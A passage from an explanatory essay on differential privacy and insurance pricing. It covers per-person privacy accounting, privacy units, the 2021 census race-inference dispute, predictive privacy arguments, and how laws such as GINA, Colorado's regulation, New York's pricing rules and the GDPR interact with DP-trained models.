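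Images that the model still got badly wrong at the end of training tended to have the largest privacy losses (ε). On CIFAR-10, the model was least accurate for cats and most accurate for cars, and the average ε was 44.2% higher for cats than for cars. In the gender task, the model was least accurate for Asian faces and most accurate for Indian faces, and the average ε was 35.1% higher for Asian faces than for Indian faces.

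So the people a model serves worst may also get the least privacy from it. Giving such a group's examples more weight in training is a common way to help, but Yu and colleagues point out that this would further increase the group's privacy losses.

### Who can see a person's figure

A person's loss depends on her data, so publishing the loss can reveal the data. Ruth's total loss in June is 0.010. Anyone who knows how much noise the insurer adds can multiply this by 200 and conclude that the squares of her monthly claim counts add up to 2, so she must have made exactly one claim in each of two months. The formal guarantee comes from the budget, which is the same for everyone. Feldman and Zrnic stress that a limit on one person's loss is not a formal guarantee by itself, because it depends on her sensitive data.

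An organisation can tell each person her own privacy-loss figure without exposing anyone else, since the figure depends only on her record and on results that are already private. But an insurer might then ask applicants to show theirs. Another problem, raised by Yu and colleagues, is that people with large privacy losses may be more likely to ask for their data to be deleted, and deletions can weaken the privacy of those who remain.

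Statistics about the losses are easier to share. Yu and colleagues computed the average loss for the handwritten digits with differential privacy at ε = 0.1 and got 0.681. The true value was 0.686.

### What counts as one record

The privacy unit in the ledger above is a customer. It could instead be a single claim, a choice covered in NIST's glossary under *event-level privacy*. An ε of 0.1 per claim would then give a customer with 40 claims an ε of 4. She could plausibly deny any one claim but might not be able to deny that she claims often, which is probably what an insurer most wants to know.

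According to Kazan and colleagues, the most common units in real deployments are one user and one user per day, but some systems protect a single action or whether someone made a trip in a given week. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* gives Google's Community Mobility Reports and Symptom Search Trends as examples of releases with time-limited units. If the unit is a user per day, the stated ε covers one day of a person's data, and the formal limit on privacy loss over a year can be 365 times as high.

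Facebook protected individual actions, such as clicks and likes, when it released data about shared web links to researchers. It set the privacy level so that the 99% of users with the fewest actions got protection close to a user-level guarantee. In their auditing guidelines, Kifer and colleagues give an example in which each action has an ε of 0.001, so a user with 1,000 actions has an ε of about 1 and a user with 3,000 has about 3.

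A target of protecting 99% of users gives the most active 1% less protection, and inactive accounts can weaken it further. Kifer and colleagues point out that if a company added 99 million inactive accounts to a dataset of one million real users, all the real users could fall outside the protected 99%. It is safer to keep at most 1,000 actions per user and then apply user-level differential privacy, although this underrepresents the most active people.

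*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained with DP from the start. The model's privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and the guarantee for each sequence is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 in ten billion. A long document can span several sequences. The training data can also include the same document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units.

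With an ε of 2 per sequence, the permitted factor for one sequence is e², or about 7. The formal guarantee is weaker for a person whose details appear in several sequences. If they appear in seven, group privacy gives an ε of 14 and a factor of about 1.2 million. Someone who appears on many web pages could have a much higher ε. The real influence of a person's data may be far smaller than these limits allow.

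NIST published its final guidance on differential privacy claims in March 2025 as Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The December 2023 draft of the same title (Near and Darais, 2023) explains that two guarantees with the same ε are not directly comparable if their δs or their units of privacy differ. A buyer of DP software should therefore ask for ε, δ and the unit. The draft also proposes future standards that would prescribe parameter settings or other solutions for the privacy hazards it describes.

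NIST adds in its announcement of the final text that members of small groups stand out more and their data may need more noise, and that there is no simple way to balance privacy and usefulness. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) warned in *Comment on "NIST SP 800-226"*, their response to the draft, that organisations could use DP to "privacy wash" their data systems.

### Losses at several organisations

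A person's privacy losses add up across organisations, but each organisation normally tracks only the losses from its own releases. Suppose a hospital, a pharmacy chain and three other organisations each publish statistics at ε = 1, and all five releases bear on the same fact about a woman's health. Her life insurer initially puts her chance of dying within the year at 2% and charges her $2,000 for a $100,000 policy. Any one release could raise her premium to at most $5,260. Together, the five releases have a total ε of 5 and could raise it to at most $75,200, although each organisation would record a loss of no more than 1.

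Kifer and colleagues discuss a similar problem for research groups that use the same dataset. If each group has its own budget, each group's guarantee holds only as long as the groups don't share their results. Kifer and colleagues suggest contracts that forbid sharing. They also consider a single budget for all the groups, which would keep the guarantee even if the groups shared results, but they expect it to run out very quickly. Neither solution would do much about an insurer that reads public releases from unrelated organisations. Those organisations would have to agree on a common budget and match their records for each person, which would itself create a sensitive database.

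People could also track their own privacy loss. Feldman and Zrnic note that under local DP, each user can run the filter herself and stop responding when her budget is used up. In principle, an app on her phone could do this for several companies at once, but it wouldn't cover records a hospital already holds.

Insurers may also have data with no privacy protection. In *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy*, Nanayakkara and Hullman (2024) note that health insurers may already have estimates of people's personal information from data brokers, companies that collect and sell such data. They write that DP may then be like "applying a bandage to a larger problem", though it could become more useful if laws restrict the brokers. The sale of a raw record has no finite ε, and the publisher of the DP statistics would not include that sale in its privacy accounting.

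### Harm without loss and loss without harm

Even a complete record of each person's privacy loss would not show who pays more. In the earlier smoking study, only the number of deaths in each group needed noise, and the researchers published those counts at ε = 1. Removing a survivor would not change either count, so individual accounting gives every survivor a privacy loss of zero, while each of the 3,000 people who died has a loss of 1.

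The study led the insurer to raise smokers' premiums from $1,500 to $2,000. The 98,000 smokers in the study who survived each pay $500 more, even though their recorded privacy loss is zero. Smokers who never took part also pay the increase. The people with the largest recorded losses have died, so they will not pay it.

Something similar probably happens when an insurer trains a model with DP-SGD. If the model gives a person a 1% chance of dying and she survives, her gradient is usually short because the prediction was nearly right. A typical smoker's record also adds little to what the model has learned from other smokers, which keeps her loss small. But the insurer can use what the model learned from those other smokers to estimate her risk and raise her premium without her record.

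A person can also have a large privacy loss when disclosure wouldn't harm them. Per-person accounting squares each contribution, so a record that would lower someone's premium counts the same way as one that would raise it. A 90-year-old smoker in excellent health is unusual and might have a large loss, but her insurer would probably charge her less if it learned about her health.

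## Whether inference from population patterns is a privacy harm

A smoker can pay $500 more because of a study that counts as causing her no privacy loss under differential privacy. Researchers disagree about whether the study still harms her privacy, and in 2021 they argued publicly about this question in relation to the US census.

### The census dispute

On April 28, 2021, the Census Bureau released a version of the 2010 census data processed with its new differentially private system and gave the public a month to comment. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) examined how the system's noise would affect the drawing of electoral districts. They also looked at predictions of voters' race, which lawyers often need in voting rights cases because most states' voter lists don't record race.

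The usual method of inferring a voter's race combines her surname with her address. Suppose that 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and that Black residents of the state are four times as likely as white residents to live in a given census block. The odds that a woman with that surname in that block is Black are 160 (40 times four) to 60, a probability of 73%. If she moves to a block where white residents are four times as likely as Black residents to live, the probability falls to 14%.

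Kenny and colleagues applied this method to about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, where the voter list records race, so they could check the predictions. These were about as accurate with the DP data as with the ordinary 2010 data. They concluded in their draft that the new system's data "may not provide universal privacy protection".

Ten specialists in DP and cryptography answered the draft in June with *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021), which compares predicting a voter's race with concluding that a smoker has a raised risk of cancer. They argue that because the prediction changes when the voter moves house, it describes how names, places and ethnicity are related rather than the voter. They see the equal accuracy as a success for DP, which is supposed to preserve such patterns while protecting each respondent.

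In the August 2021 version of their paper, Kenny and colleagues found that the noise often changed the predictions for individual voters, and so which voters were misclassified, without changing overall accuracy. When they re-analysed a lawsuit over school board elections in East Ramapo, New York, using the differentially private data, they identified too few minority voters and found fewer majority-minority districts.

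The argument of the ten researchers has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An observer could have drawn the inference about a woman without her record.
2. If such inferences violated privacy, then science would violate privacy.
3. The inference is therefore not a breach of her privacy.

### Opting out when nobody's record is essential

In the census case, the claim that her record was unnecessary for the prediction is safest for large blocks. One resident makes up half a percent of a block of 200 people but a fifth of a block of five, so the racial mix of the smaller block partly describes her. Kenny and colleagues tested data with ε of 4.5 and 12.2. At 12.2, one record could in principle multiply an observer's odds by about 200,000, so the formal guarantee doesn't settle whether her record mattered. The claim therefore depends mostly on how the prediction method works.

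A more serious objection is that the claim may hold only for people taken one at a time. Any one smoker could have left the smoking study without changing its result, but if all the smokers had left, there would have been no result. A researcher can truthfully tell each smoker that her participation makes no difference, and they can all still pay more because of what their combined data revealed.

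In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) use the term "tyranny of the minority" for cases where information that a few people disclose makes it possible to infer the same information about others. Their example is the American retailer Target, which studied the purchases of customers who had signed up for its baby shower registry. It then looked for the same purchases among customers who had never told it about a pregnancy, to find out which of them were probably pregnant.

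Barocas and Nissenbaum add that refusing consent matters less as the people who do consent become more representative of the population. Suppose a company has a million customers and a random 10,000 of them agree to say whether they smoke. If 20% of the 10,000 smoke, the company can estimate the share among all its customers to within about 0.8 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The refusal of the other 990,000 does not prevent this estimate. It would matter more if they smoked at a different rate from the people who agreed, because the estimate would be biased.

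Stronger consent rules for people who contribute data may not help others affected by its use. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) imagines Adam, a former gang member who posts photographs of his tattoos online to help identify other members. A company trains a recognition tool on such photographs, and the police use it to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Viljoen calls the link between Adam and the company a vertical relation, and the link between Adam and Ben a horizontal one. Giving Adam more control over his photographs would improve the vertical relation but would not help Ben, since Adam is happy with how the company uses them.

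Defenders of DP can reply that they never promised to prevent this harm. In *Between Privacy and Utility*, Seeman and Susser (2024) quote Dwork's own warning that what is learned from a database can harm people who are not in it. Defenders can add that hiding the group's pattern would make the smoking study useless, and that a smoker may have no right to stop other people from sharing facts about their own health. These are good reasons not to blame DP for the harm, but defenders who give them also concede that the smoker can't avoid it by opting out.

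### How one person's data lowers the price of another's

The same problem affects the payment people will accept for their data. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that wants to estimate something about each user, such as her preferences. It defines the leaked information about a user as the reduction in the average squared error of the platform's estimate. The platform gains from leaked information and the user loses, but how much leaks depends on other users' data as well as her own.

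Take two users, Mia and Nora, whose characteristics have a correlation of ρ. If Mia sells her data, the platform learns everything about Mia and a share ρ² of what there is to learn about Nora. Nora can now protect only the remaining 1 − ρ², so the lowest price she will accept is

value of her privacy × (1 − ρ²)

Suppose that full information about either woman is worth $100 to the platform, and that Mia values her privacy at $50 and Nora at $300. If the two are unrelated, the platform buys Mia's data for $50 and leaves Nora alone, because her price is too high. The outcome changes as the correlation rises:

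| Correlation | Who sells | Mia receives | Nora receives | Nora's loss after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mia | $50 | nothing | $0 |
| 0.5 | Mia | $50 | nothing | $75 |
| 0.95 | both | $5 | $29 | $271 |
| 0.99 | both | $1 | $6 | $294 |

At a correlation of 0.95, Mia's data alone reveal about 90% of what there is to know about Nora. The rest is worth about $10 to the platform, but it pays Nora $29 because owning her data cuts the price of Mia's from $50 to $5. Together, the two women receive $34 for privacy they value at $350. The platform gains information worth $200, so the three together are $150 worse off than if neither woman had sold her data.

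Acemoglu and colleagues find that when the correlation is close to 1, the outcome is efficient if Nora values her privacy no more than the platform values the information, though the platform gets most of the gain. The more she values her privacy, the worse the outcome. Competition between platforms doesn't fix the problem and may make it worse.

Users can accept low prices for their data and still care about privacy, though people often take those prices as evidence that they don't. In this example, Nora accepts $29 although she values her privacy at $300. Her price reflects only what her own decision can still change, much like the opt-out bound on Gertrude's premium.

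Acemoglu and colleagues propose that an intermediary transform each user's data to remove its correlation with other people's. This is almost the reverse of differential privacy, which hides the contributor and keeps the pattern. It would not suit a smoking study, which aims to learn about other smokers from the participants. The model also assumes that users gain nothing, apart from any payment, when the platform learns more about them, so it leaves out the non-smokers whose premiums fell by $500 once the insurer could tell them apart from smokers.

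### Restricting a use without suppressing the finding

The ten researchers write that counting the smoking inference as a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack". Nanayakkara and Hullman agree that a complete ban on such inferences would prevent most scientific work. This is a strong argument against forbidding anyone to learn that smoking causes cancer, but a much weaker one against limiting what a company may do to a particular smoker once it has learned this.

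*Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) separates these two steps. A statistic about smokers describes a population, while a prediction that Alice will develop cancer is a guess about one person. Mühlhoff calls the difference the "prediction gap". He defines a violation of predictive privacy as predicting personal information about someone without her knowledge or against her will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. Under this definition, an employer that rejects an applicant because a model predicts she is prone to depression has violated her privacy, whether or not the prediction is correct.

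Mühlhoff would restrict predictive models rather than ban them. Organisations may already use personal data only for specified purposes, and he would extend this rule to anonymous data and trained models. Permitted purposes might include health research and spam filtering. Researchers could still find and publish the link between smoking and cancer. A supervisory body might also have to register and approve a model before anyone builds it, and affected groups could demand information about the model and ask for its correction or deletion.

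These limits would be hard to apply to a published finding. A regulator can inspect a model on a company's servers, but anyone can read in a journal that smokers die earlier and put the death rates into a spreadsheet. For findings this simple, a limit would have to restrict how the insurer uses its customers' details.

The prediction gap is also less of a problem for insurers than for employers. An employer who rejects Alice acts as if the prediction were true of her, whereas an insurer only charges her the average cost of people like her. She may still object, but she would be objecting to risk-based pricing in general, which is much older than predictive models.

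Mühlhoff accepts that bank advisers, doctors and recruiters made predictions about people long before AI, but he worries that a company can now apply a model to millions of people at almost no extra cost. He therefore adds a broader definition of predictive privacy as protecting the community against the predictive power of large data processors. This definition explains why a platform is more worrying than a bank adviser, but it sets no threshold for how much predictive power is too much.

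### What depends on the word "privacy"

Seeman and Susser imagine a hospital system that studies a rare genetic disease in a small group of patients. A technology company runs the analysis with DP, and the patients agree to take part after hearing that the analysis won't reveal sensitive information about their disease status. A life insurer then combines the published results with data on consumer spending, identifies people with the disease and raises their rates.

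The patients say the insurer discriminated against them because of a condition that was supposed to stay private. The company replies that its system worked as intended and that the insurer could have reached similar conclusions without the published statistics. It adds that the insurer acted on predicted risk, so people without the disease may be paying more too.

If the company is right about the facts, it may have kept its promise under DP, and the patients would then have no complaint against it. That wouldn't settle whether the insurer should be able to charge the patients more, or whether the cost of their illness should fall on them, on the insurer's other customers or on taxpayers. The company's last point hardly helps its case, since it means that the insurer also overcharges people who don't have the disease.

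Defenders of DP have good reasons to define privacy harm narrowly. Nanayakkara and Hullman note that the law requires the Census Bureau both to publish statistics and to keep responses confidential. If every accurate guess based on a statistic were a breach of confidentiality, the Bureau could not do both. Seeman and Susser also call it reasonable for DP's proponents to say that it was not designed to address harms of this kind. They cite a 2013 essay by Dwork and Deirdre Mulligan, *It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair*. A person can likewise believe that a surcharge is unfair but not a privacy harm.

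Critics fear that once an organisation has dealt with privacy, it will stop asking whether its uses of data are justified. Barocas and Nissenbaum write that when people have consented or the data are anonymous, almost any use becomes permissible, because nobody has to judge its purpose. In medical research, by contrast, a review board decides whether a study's benefits justify its risks before any patient sees a consent form. This criticism concerns how organisations make decisions, and a company could meet it by reviewing its pricing separately, whether or not it calls the harm a privacy harm.

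### Privacy guarantees as a reason to collect more

DP could also make such harms more common by encouraging people to share data. In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, Mühlhoff calls predictive privacy and differential privacy "antagonists". He argues that the promise of anonymity makes people more willing to share sensitive information, which companies then use to train models that they can apply to anyone. He suggests that industry promotes DP for this reason, but gives no evidence about companies' motives.

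The mechanism is plausible. If the $20 limit on what Gertrude's own record can cost her persuades enough people to join a study that would otherwise have failed, every coffee drinker may face the $1,000 increase. Their participation would also let doctors learn about the danger. Nanayakkara and Hullman list as an open question whether people share more data when an organisation uses DP, so it is unclear how often DP makes such a study possible. They still advise policymakers to be wary when DP is used to justify invasive collection of data that isn't needed.

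Seeman and Susser make a more cautious version of this criticism. They call DP "a major advance" and say that the problems they describe are not inevitable. They are concerned that DP directs attention to the risk of releasing results from data an organisation already holds, and away from whether it should have collected the data at all. Their example is Google and Facebook using DP to justify collecting more data for targeted advertising, which they consider harder to defend than medical research.

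They also think that the choice of ε tends to favour the people who use the data. Analysts can say exactly how much error they can tolerate, but few participants could say how large an ε they would accept. Organisations therefore often look for the smallest ε that meets their accuracy targets, and raise it if the results are too noisy. Something like this happened with the census. According to Kenny and colleagues, the Census Bureau responded to their draft and other comments by planning a further increase in the privacy loss budget.

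Seeman and Susser want participants to have a say in the upper limit on ε, and organisations to disclose any risky inferences their results make possible. For the hospital study, disclosure would mean telling patients that a life insurer might use the findings to set prices. This wouldn't protect people who never took part, but it would stop the promise of privacy from misleading those who did.

### One finding used for screening and for premiums

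Suppose a differentially private study finds that people who buy heartburn tablets every week have a 2% chance of dying within the year, compared with 1% for everyone else, because some of them have an undiagnosed illness. A public health service uses shopping records to invite 10,000 weekly buyers for screening. Without screening, about 200 would die within the year. If early treatment prevents a quarter of these deaths, it saves about 50 lives.

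A life insurer then reads the same study. It had been charging everyone $1,100 for a $100,000 policy. It now checks its customers' shopping records and charges weekly buyers $2,000 and everyone else $1,000.

The health service and the insurer draw the same inference from the same finding, and neither needs the person's record to be in the study. So by the ten researchers' reasoning, neither has violated her privacy. That conclusion seems right for the screening, and applying it to the premium is consistent, but it gives no reason to treat the two uses differently. Anyone who objects to the $2,000 premium needs another argument, for example that it is unfair to charge people for an illness they don't know they have.

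Mühlhoff's first definition has the opposite problem, because the health service may have violated people's predictive privacy while saving their lives. It also predicted something personal about them without their knowledge and treated them differently as a result. It could avoid this by asking permission before looking at anyone's shopping records, but it would then miss some people who are ill. His limits on the use of predictions work better here, since a regulator could allow predictions for screening but not for pricing. Mühlhoff names refusing insurance because of a predicted illness as a harmful use, even when the prediction is accurate.

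Viljoen compares two organisations that collect the same detailed data on household water use. Watercorp, a company, might use it to raise prices at peak times or sell what it learns to insurers. Waterorg, a public authority, uses it to share out water fairly during droughts. Viljoen argues that the important difference is whether the people affected have a say in how an organisation uses the data, and that rules based on individual consent ignore this difference. She thinks Waterorg could even be justified in making collection compulsory. A resident who withholds her data gains little, because the authority can learn about households like hers from her neighbours. If many people refused, the poorest and driest districts would suffer most.

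On this view, the screening programme is easier to defend than the surcharge if the health service answers to the public and the insurer doesn't. But a democratic decision might not help the people who buy the tablets, because the nine out of ten policyholders who save $100 a year from the surcharge could vote to keep it. Viljoen recognises that democratic institutions have to balance majority interests with special concern for some minorities, but that principle doesn't determine how much extra the remaining tenth should pay.

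The surcharge could also undermine the screening. If customers learn that weekly purchases raise their premiums, some will pay in cash or stop buying the tablets, and the health service won't find them. A ban on using shopping records to set premiums would remove that incentive and return everyone's premium to $1,100. Weekly buyers would then save $900 a year, and everyone else would pay $100 more.

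## Laws that govern the insurance or pricing decision

Most laws on insurance and pricing limit which facts a company may use about a customer or which price differences it may charge. Few depend on whose records trained the model. For example, a ban on using shopping records to set premiums would apply whether or not the insurer trained its model with differential privacy, because the ban restricts how the insurer uses a customer's details.

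| Law | What it turns on | Effect of DP training |
|---|---|---|
| US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act | A health insurer's use of a customer's genetic information | None |
| US Affordable Care Act | Which factors can change a health premium, and by how much | None |
| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 | Whether an insurer's outside data and models lead to unfair discrimination | Almost none |
| New York's disclosure law | Use of a shopper's own data to set her price | None |
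| New York's One Fair Price Act (awaiting the governor) | The same, plus handling personal data for that purpose | None for the price |
| EU AI Act | Use of AI to price life or health insurance | May help with some duties |
| GDPR on automated decisions | Whether a machine alone makes a significant decision | None |
| GDPR on anonymous data | Whether anyone could identify a person from the data or model | Helps, but no ε is officially enough |

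### Genetic tests and health premiums

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA), a 2008 US federal law, prohibits health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or decide who is eligible for coverage. Genetic information includes a person's genetic tests, their relatives' genetic tests, and their family's medical history. GINA therefore covers some of what an insurer could learn about a person from their relatives, a case where differential privacy offers weaker protection.

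GINA does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. A life insurer can ask for a genetic test result and charge more because of it, unless state law forbids this, as Florida's has since 2020.

DP does not change which insurers GINA restricts. A health insurer that trained a model on a million genomes at ε = 0.1 still could not legally use a customer's genetic test result in that model to set her premium. GINA would let a life insurer do so even if the model had no privacy protection. In the earlier example of a hospital whose DP study helped a life insurer find people with a rare genetic disease, the patients would have no claim against the insurer under GINA. Their claim would be uncertain even against a health insurer, because a guess based on spending habits is not a genetic test.

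The Affordable Care Act closes most of this gap for health insurance. Since 2014, insurers that sell to individuals and small employers have been able to vary a plan's premium only by age, area, family size and tobacco use. They can charge smokers at most 50% more than non-smokers of the same age in the same area. An insurer in this market can't charge people more for buying mints, however well that predicts illness.

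### Colorado's test for unfair discrimination

Colorado instead regulates the results of an insurer's pricing. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) originally applied to life insurers and has covered car insurers and health plans since October 2025. It concerns data from outside the usual underwriting process. The Casualty Actuarial Society lists credit scores, shopping patterns and telematics (records of how someone drives) as examples. Insurers had to comply fully by July 1, 2026.

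The rule requires insurers to have a system for checking whether their use of such data, or of models built on it, could result in unfair discrimination. According to *Colorado Amends 3 CCR 702-10* (2025), a compliance alert from the insurance industry organisation AAIS, this means checking for discrimination that the state's quantitative tests would detect. The underlying 2021 statute protects people from unfair discrimination based on characteristics such as race, religion, sex and disability.

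An insurer could fail such a test at almost any useful ε. Suppose two racial groups have the same death rate, but a model that uses shopping data charges one group an average of $1,300 and the other $1,100. If the $200 difference comes from a pattern across many thousands of records, DP training will leave it almost unchanged. DP could also make quotes less accurate for small groups.

The tests also require information about race, which insurers rarely collect. A 2023 draft of Colorado's testing rule for life insurers proposed estimating race from names and addresses to look for unfair prices. Researchers argued about this kind of inference in the census dispute.

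The rule would probably not help the nonsmoker who regularly buys mints. Charging her more because of a false inference that she smokes is not discrimination against a protected group unless such surcharges fall more heavily on, say, one race or sex.

### New York's notice and the proposed ban

New York has required a notice on some personalized prices since November 2025. Under *Section 349-A* (New York State Senate, 2025), a seller that uses an algorithm and data specific to the shopper to set a price must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

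A shop that enters each shopper's location and purchase history into a pricing model to set her price has to display the notice, even if it trained the model on past sales with DP. It would not need the notice if it offered everyone the same price, even if it trained the model without DP. Sellers that ignore a warning from the state's attorney general face a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. The law survived a free speech challenge by the National Retail Federation, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026), but it does not limit the prices that sellers can charge.

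In June 2026 the New York legislature passed a bill that would ban personalized prices. The governor has until December 31 to act on it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). On December 1 a business group was still urging a veto because the bill would also curb personalized discounts, Bolt reported in *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto* (2026).

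The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) bans "surveillance pricing", which it defines as using personal data in an algorithm to offer customers different prices for the same goods or services. It also forbids companies to collect, use, keep or sell personal data for that purpose, which appears to cover training records as well as the shopper's details. Using DP-SGD would not avoid this second ban, because the company still uses raw records during training. A company that passed on only DP statistics might have a better argument that the ban doesn't apply, since the bill defines personal data as data that could reasonably be linked to a specific consumer or device.

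The bill also restricts discounts based on inference. A shop could offer a discount to customers who say they are teachers, but it could not infer from other data who is a teacher and give the discount on that basis. Few laws distinguish so clearly between facts a customer provides and facts a seller infers. Discounts based on past purchases would remain legal under certain conditions.

Both the notice and the proposed ban exempt insurers, so a life insurer in New York would not violate either one by using shopping data to conclude that a customer smokes.

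### Other states and the question of cost

In April 2026, Maryland became the first state to restrict personalized pricing. Its law covers large food shops and delivery services. According to DLA Piper's *Maryland’s dynamic pricing crackdown* (2026), they may not use personal data to charge particular consumers or classes of consumers more. Connecticut followed in May with rules for retailers generally. Inside Privacy reports that the pricing rules in one Connecticut bill, SB 4, take effect on October 1, 2026, and Consumer Reports says those in another, HB 5563, take effect on July 1, 2027. New York City's council approved its own ban on November 12, according to Tissera's *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council* (2026).

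New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act, which covers groceries and takes effect on August 1, 2027, is the first of the state laws to let shoppers sue. Shoppers can bring class actions and recover three times their losses if the violation was wilful, according to a guide by the law firm Skadden (2026). If a shop wilfully overcharged 100,000 people by $1 a week for a year, they would lose $5.2 million in total and could recover $15.6 million.

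The act allows price differences that reflect the reasonable cost of supplying different customers. The New Jersey Governor's Office says the act targets prices based on what an algorithm predicts a shopper is willing or able to pay. An insurer that charges smokers $1,000 more because they cost $1,000 more to insure is setting its price by cost. Even if a law like New Jersey's covered insurers, an exception for costs might still allow them to charge smokers more.

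### Instacart's prices

The grocery delivery company Instacart became an early test of New York's disclosure law. Groundwork Collaborative's *Groundwork Celebrates Passage of New York’s One Fair Price Act* (2026) says the campaign group's own investigation revealed the company's pricing experiments. On January 8, 2026, the state's attorney general wrote to Instacart about reports of "substantial price variations among shoppers", as quoted in Duane Morris' *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect* (2026). According to Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price*, the reports concerned identical products from the same stores, and the letter also questioned whether Instacart's disclosures were clear enough.

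The letter opened an inquiry but did not establish that Instacart used personal data to set the prices. DP training would not have removed the price differences either way. Suppose half of the shoppers see an item at $10 and the other half at $12. If the app chooses between the prices at random, no shopper's data affects the prices, so they satisfy DP at ε = 0, but half of the shoppers still pay $2 more. New York's notice requirement and its proposed ban might not apply to random prices either, since both depend on the use of personal data.

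If an algorithm instead chooses the $12 price because of a shopper's past behaviour, training it with DP protects the people whose records it learned from, but the shopper still pays the extra $2. The existing law would require a notice beside her price, and the proposed ban would generally forbid that price.

### General Motors' driving data

DP could have prevented much more of the harm in the case of General Motors (GM) and its subsidiary OnStar. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that GM used a misleading process to enrol drivers in OnStar's connected vehicle service and its Smart Driver feature. It also alleged that GM collected precise locations and driving behaviour from millions of vehicles and sold the data without drivers' consent. The buyers included consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on individuals. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Finalizes GM OnStar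 Order Over Geolocation Data Practices* notes that insurers use these agencies.

GM settled the allegations, and the FTC made its order final in January 2026. The order bars GM for five years from giving drivers' location or behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, with some exceptions, GM must also get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their vehicles.

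Suppose an insurer adds $500 a year for drivers who often brake hard, and thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain woman is one of them. Based on that estimate, it would add $100 to her premium. Her driving record could show that she does often brake hard, which would raise the surcharge to $500. If GM had instead published only differentially private statistics at ε = 0.1 per driver, her own record could have raised the insurer's estimate to at most 21.6% and the surcharge to about $108.

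The privacy unit would have to be a driver or a vehicle rather than a trip, because a driver's total ε could reach 100 over 1,000 trips in a year.

Insurers would still have learned from the statistics how hard braking relates to accidents. An insurer could use that finding to price anyone whose driving it already tracks, for example through an app that offers discounts to careful drivers. But it would need information about each driver from a source other than the statistics, and in this case GM sold that information. The FTC's order also restricts the sharing of records. If a driver consents, GM can share her data with insurers, and the order does not regulate the premium they charge her.

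### European rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car insurance. The developer of a high-risk system must check its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. Insurers must assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they use it, and a customer can ask them to explain its role in a decision that significantly affects her. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months.

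DP may help developers meet some of these duties. They are sometimes allowed to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, but only with strong privacy safeguards, and DP could be one of them. But DP also reduces accuracy for small groups, which could make the duties on accuracy and bias harder to meet. None of these duties limits how much more an insurer can charge a smoker than a non-smoker.

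Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects. One exception covers decisions needed for a contract, but an insurer that relies on it must let the customer ask for human review and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if another company relies heavily on the score. Article 22 could also apply to a firm that sells risk scores to insurers, whether or not it trained its model with DP.

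DP matters most in deciding what counts as personal data. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, meaning information from which nobody could identify a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. A small ε is good evidence of this, but the Board did not say what value would be small enough.

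The GDPR applies when a company uses a model on someone's personal data, even if the model itself is anonymous. An insurer that persuaded a regulator that its DP-trained model contains no personal data would still be processing personal data each time it entered a customer's age and smoking habits to produce a quote.

### Patterns that outlast the records

The unnamed insurer described earlier relies on this boundary between personal and anonymous data when it computes DP summaries and then deletes its customers' records. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the summaries could include claim rates by age group, regional climate risks and indicators of chronic illness. Deleting the records helps the company comply with the GDPR's right to erasure and similar laws elsewhere. The Forum notes that regulators could still clarify whether DP outputs are legally anonymous and what privacy budget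 is acceptable.

A customer who stays with the insurer for years can appear in many of its regular snapshots. Suppose the insurer wants to limit her total ε to 1 over ten years. With one snapshot a year, each can use ε = 0.1, and a single count has an average error of 10. With monthly snapshots, each can use only ε = 1/120, and the average error rises to 120. An error of that size hardly matters in a count of 100,000 customers, but it could completely hide the number who have a rare illness.

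The deletion helps a former customer who applies again years later. The insurer no longer has a record of her old claims, so it can't use them against her unless it asks her about them or buys the information elsewhere.

The insurer can still use the summaries to charge later customers more. Suppose they show that people with a certain chronic illness have a 2% chance of dying within the year, compared with 1% for others. A new customer who declares the illness on her application pays $2,000 instead of $1,000 for a $100,000 life policy. She was never in the data, so she has no record to delete, and erasure requests from earlier customers would not remove the pattern. If the insurer had deleted everything, it might have had to charge both groups the same until it collected enough new claims or bought mortality tables.

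As the Future of Privacy Forum suggests, more accurate tables could lower premiums and help keep cover available in places insurers would otherwise avoid, such as areas exposed to extreme weather. Better information about who is expensive to insure also raises premiums for those people. It lowers the average premium only if insurers had been adding a margin for uncertainty or if competition forces them to pass on savings.

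### What it costs to ignore a risk factor

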